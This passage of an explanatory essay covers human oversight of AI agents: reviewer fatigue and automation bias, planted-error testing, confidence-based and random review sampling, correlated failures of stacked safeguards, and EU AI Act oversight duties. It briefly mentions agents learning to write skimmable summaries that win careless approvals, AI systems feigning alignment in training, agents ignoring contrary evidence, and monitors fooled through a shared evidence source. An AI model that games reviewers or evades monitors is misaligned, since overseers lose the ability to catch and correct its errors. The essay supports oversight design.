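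An office agent that pauses for approval has the same weakness if pausing is unsafe. A refund can usually wait until Monday for approval, but an agent that pauses halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them unusable until somebody answers.

### What happens to reviewers' attention

The audit calculation assumed that the auditor stays alert. If she recognizes only half of the wrong refunds she checks, the average number of failures per fault rises from 2.6 to 2.7, too small a change to notice. But clusters of more than 1,000 failures become about 150 times more common, going from one every 5,500 years to one every 36.

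*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that agents cause this kind of decline. An agent that constantly asks for approval produces "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. If an agent rarely needs help, its overseer loses track of what it is doing and gets out of practice at the underlying work, and so is poorly prepared when a rare failure occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this second problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

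The argument also includes a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, careless approvals reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries make reviewers more careless.

Sending people fewer requests reduces fatigue but leaves them less involved in the work, so an operator can't solve both problems by adjusting the number of requests alone. The paper suggests reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgement and having them regularly do the underlying task without AI.

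This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older forms of automation, early studies of chatbots, and users' own accounts. It doesn't measure how fast detection declines among people who oversee agents. It answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through many steps. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

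*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, provides more direct evidence. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Sometimes they had useful evidence but misread it. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The study is small and covers only programming, so we can't use it to estimate q for other work, but it is a good reason not to look for blind spots by asking reviewers how sure they are.

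Human review can also come too late. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers did little monitoring in real time, and that reviewing finished work was the most visible part of their oversight. They also restricted agents' settings beforehand and planned tasks with the agents. Reviewing finished code works well if nobody has released it yet. If the agent's actions take effect immediately, a later review can only prevent further failures in the same cluster.

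Automation bias may do more damage than drifting attention, because a reviewer who trusts a plausible answer once will probably trust it again. The same fault then gets past the same person every time, as in the last row of the audit table. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, and that nobody grant an approval they benefit from. Breaks and rotation help with fatigue, but switching to another reviewer with the same training won't remove a shared blind spot.

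Operators can plant errors to give reviewers practice when real failures are rare, and to measure how attentive reviewers are. If one case in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 40 a day sees a real failure about once every 25 working days. Planting one error a day gives her regular practice. If she catches 45 of the first 60, her detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 63% and 84%. The operator must ensure that planted errors never take effect, and should tell staff how it will use the results. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may turn it into a performance target.

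### How much review deployed agents receive

In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. These figures come from 60 answers collected between July and October 2025, mostly through conferences and professional networks. The researchers don't treat them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is, and agents may run longer now.

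Most of the existing agents in the survey worked with people close by, so their good record is weak evidence of how they would perform alone. The same is true of a robotaxi with remote assistants. Short runs also don't guarantee close supervision, because a person who intervenes every ten steps may only be answering a question.

The amount of review an agent needs depends on how well the operator can pick out the cases it gets wrong. In the notation of *READY or Not*, if the operator accepts a share c of the agent's work without review, the reliability of the whole system is

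R = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h,

where a is the agent's accuracy on the accepted cases and a_h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, reviewers see 30% of its work, and they get 95% of those cases right. If the operator chooses the 30% at random, R is about 85%. If the operator can choose so well that the agent is right on 95% of the accepted cases, R is 95%.

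The study tested this on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and the least confident answers went to review. On its own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy overall, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore required 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, even though it was slightly more accurate on its own.

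A target of 76% still allows nearly one wrong answer in four, so these percentages don't indicate what safe medical use would require. If the reviewers' success rate is assumed, the method also gives the lowest rate at which the agent would still qualify. In the example above, with good selection and a target of 90%, reviewers would have to succeed at least 78% of the time, ignoring sampling error. An operator could plant errors to test whether they do.

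R is an average, which is the more serious problem for clusters. The method allows an optional limit on extreme losses, but the 76% target counts every error equally. If an agent is confidently wrong in the same way every time, selecting cases by confidence sends none of those errors to review.

### Where to spend limited review

Suppose the refund agent makes 4,000 payments a day, and one reviewer can properly examine 40 of them, at 12 minutes each. She could look at every payment for about seven seconds, examine 40 at random, or concentrate on the riskiest or least familiar payments.

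| Use of the reviewer's day | Frequent small failures | Rare large clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment | Catches obvious mistakes | Catches a repeated fault early only if seven seconds is enough to recognize it |
| Random 1% | Prevents few, but measures how common they are | Reaches a repeated fault after about 100 failures on average |
| Highest-risk payments | Misses most of them | Can prevent a single disastrous action, but misses a fault whose failures all look minor |
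| Unfamiliar situations | Misses familiar mistakes | Can catch a new kind of fault early, but misses one that looks routine |

Checking every action is worthwhile when there are few actions or each could be disastrous. Spending 12 minutes on each of 4,000 daily payments would take 100 reviewers. A single reviewer would have about seven seconds per payment, which risks approval fatigue.

Reviewing the riskiest actions is the best protection against a single severe failure. If an agent is about to delete a production database, a random check of 1% of actions has a 99% chance of missing it. If a rule sends every deletion to a person, that person will stop it if they are paying attention. But a refund that is 2% too large looks like any other refund, so a risk score based on size would never select it, even if the agent repeated the mistake 10,000 times.

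Having people review unfamiliar cases helps with rare inputs that a small test would probably have lacked, such as an invoice in two currencies. This depends on software that can recognize which cases are unfamiliar. The software would miss an old kind of invoice that starts to cause failures after a policy change, because the invoice would look normal.

The operator must therefore still review a random sample, because it is the only one of these affordable options that gives every failure a known chance of review. Random sampling doesn't depend on predicting what will go wrong. It also gives the operator an unbiased estimate of the failure rate and a way to find failures that the risk score misses. An agent can't avoid review by learning which actions look suspicious, as long as the operator chooses the sample after the agent has acted.

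The random sample need not take much of the reviewer's day. By the 4.6/B rule, 18 random checks a day make clusters above 1,000 a hundred times rarer, and two a day do the same for clusters above 10,000. If she makes only two random checks, she has 38 left for risky and unfamiliar payments. The operator should keep those two even after months in which they reveal nothing, since long quiet periods are to be expected when large clusters are rare.

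Some teams already combine these approaches. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams that used a language model to score an agent's answers. These teams sent the low-confidence answers to experts and also checked a random share of the high-confidence ones.

### When several layers fail together

Operators often put several checks in a row and hope that at least one will work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on whether the checks fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

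A little dependence between safeguards is enough to remove most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose each of ten safeguards fails 10% of the time, but some shared condition disables all ten on 1% of occasions. The chance that they all fail together is then about 1 in 100, which is 100 million times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would leave it at about 1 in 100.

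Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven methods of alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). They asked whether each method would fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or an AI system that pretends to be aligned during training. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on human ratings, ratings from another AI system, or the judgements of a weaker AI system. According to their analysis, all three would fail under the same five conditions. One reason is that each method needs a person or another AI system to judge the model's work, so it fails if judging the work is about as hard as doing it.

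Other pairs of techniques share fewer failure conditions. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think that, of the seven conditions, only training that generalizes dangerously to new situations would defeat both.

They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on their reading of the literature rather than experiments. They record whether a method has a weakness, not how often that weakness matters, so two methods that share five weaknesses might still rarely fail together. Their table and text also disagree in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both.

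The analysis covers training methods but not monitoring. An operator can make the same kind of table for the checks around an agent, as in this invented example.

| Condition | Employee who reads the agent's summaries | AI monitor that reads the same summaries | Nightly comparison of bank payments with orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary leaves out a payment | fails | fails | works |
| 1,000 cases arrive in one day | fails | works | works |
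| A customer gets a correct-looking refund without being entitled to it | may fail | may fail | fails |

The employee and the AI monitor depend on the same source of evidence, so they are not two independent layers. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI systems that approve payments. In that study, every reliable way of fooling the systems worked through a source they shared. A rule that counted independent sources was as safe as the best rule that counted the monitors' votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the voting rule blocked 7.4%.

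Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 74% of their own 95 failed runs, and that human review could have caught it in 33%. These estimates are judgements based on logs, and nobody reran the tasks with a judge in place. A judge might also ignore the evidence, as the agents usually did. In 19 of the runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on anyway.

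An extra layer of oversight can also work in one place and fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and the business lost money. A later version, with a better model and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Testing only in Anthropic's offices would have made the second agent look like a dependable safeguard.

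### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and intervene or override the system. They must also stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much.

These duties are limited in scope. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used as safety components of certain products or those for use in listed areas like education and the administration of justice. Many agents will fall outside those categories, probably including one that only issues refunds. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

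*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act's oversight rules are a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people. The Act also divides responsibility among the companies that supply the model, build the system and use it. As a result, the company using an agent can have a duty to oversee it but lack the information to do so.

A common objection to such laws is that a company can comply by appointing a human overseer who has no real control. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person is not a meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the agent has made an important change. It calls for a clear limit on what the agent may do alone, a checkpoint before risky actions, an independent basis for the overseer's judgement, and an overseer whose decision can stop the agent.

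The objection rightly warns against treating a person's presence as proof of oversight, but the legal duty still has some value. A rule that people must be able to override the system gives a regulator grounds to object if the stop button doesn't work. However, the listed abilities include no minimum detection rate or maximum time to stop the agent. An operator can show that its oversight is real by reporting its detection rate and stopping time, along with the longest queue its reviewers have faced. If one employee has seven seconds for each of 4,000 payments and sees only the agent's own summaries, those figures will show that the agent is running unsupervised.
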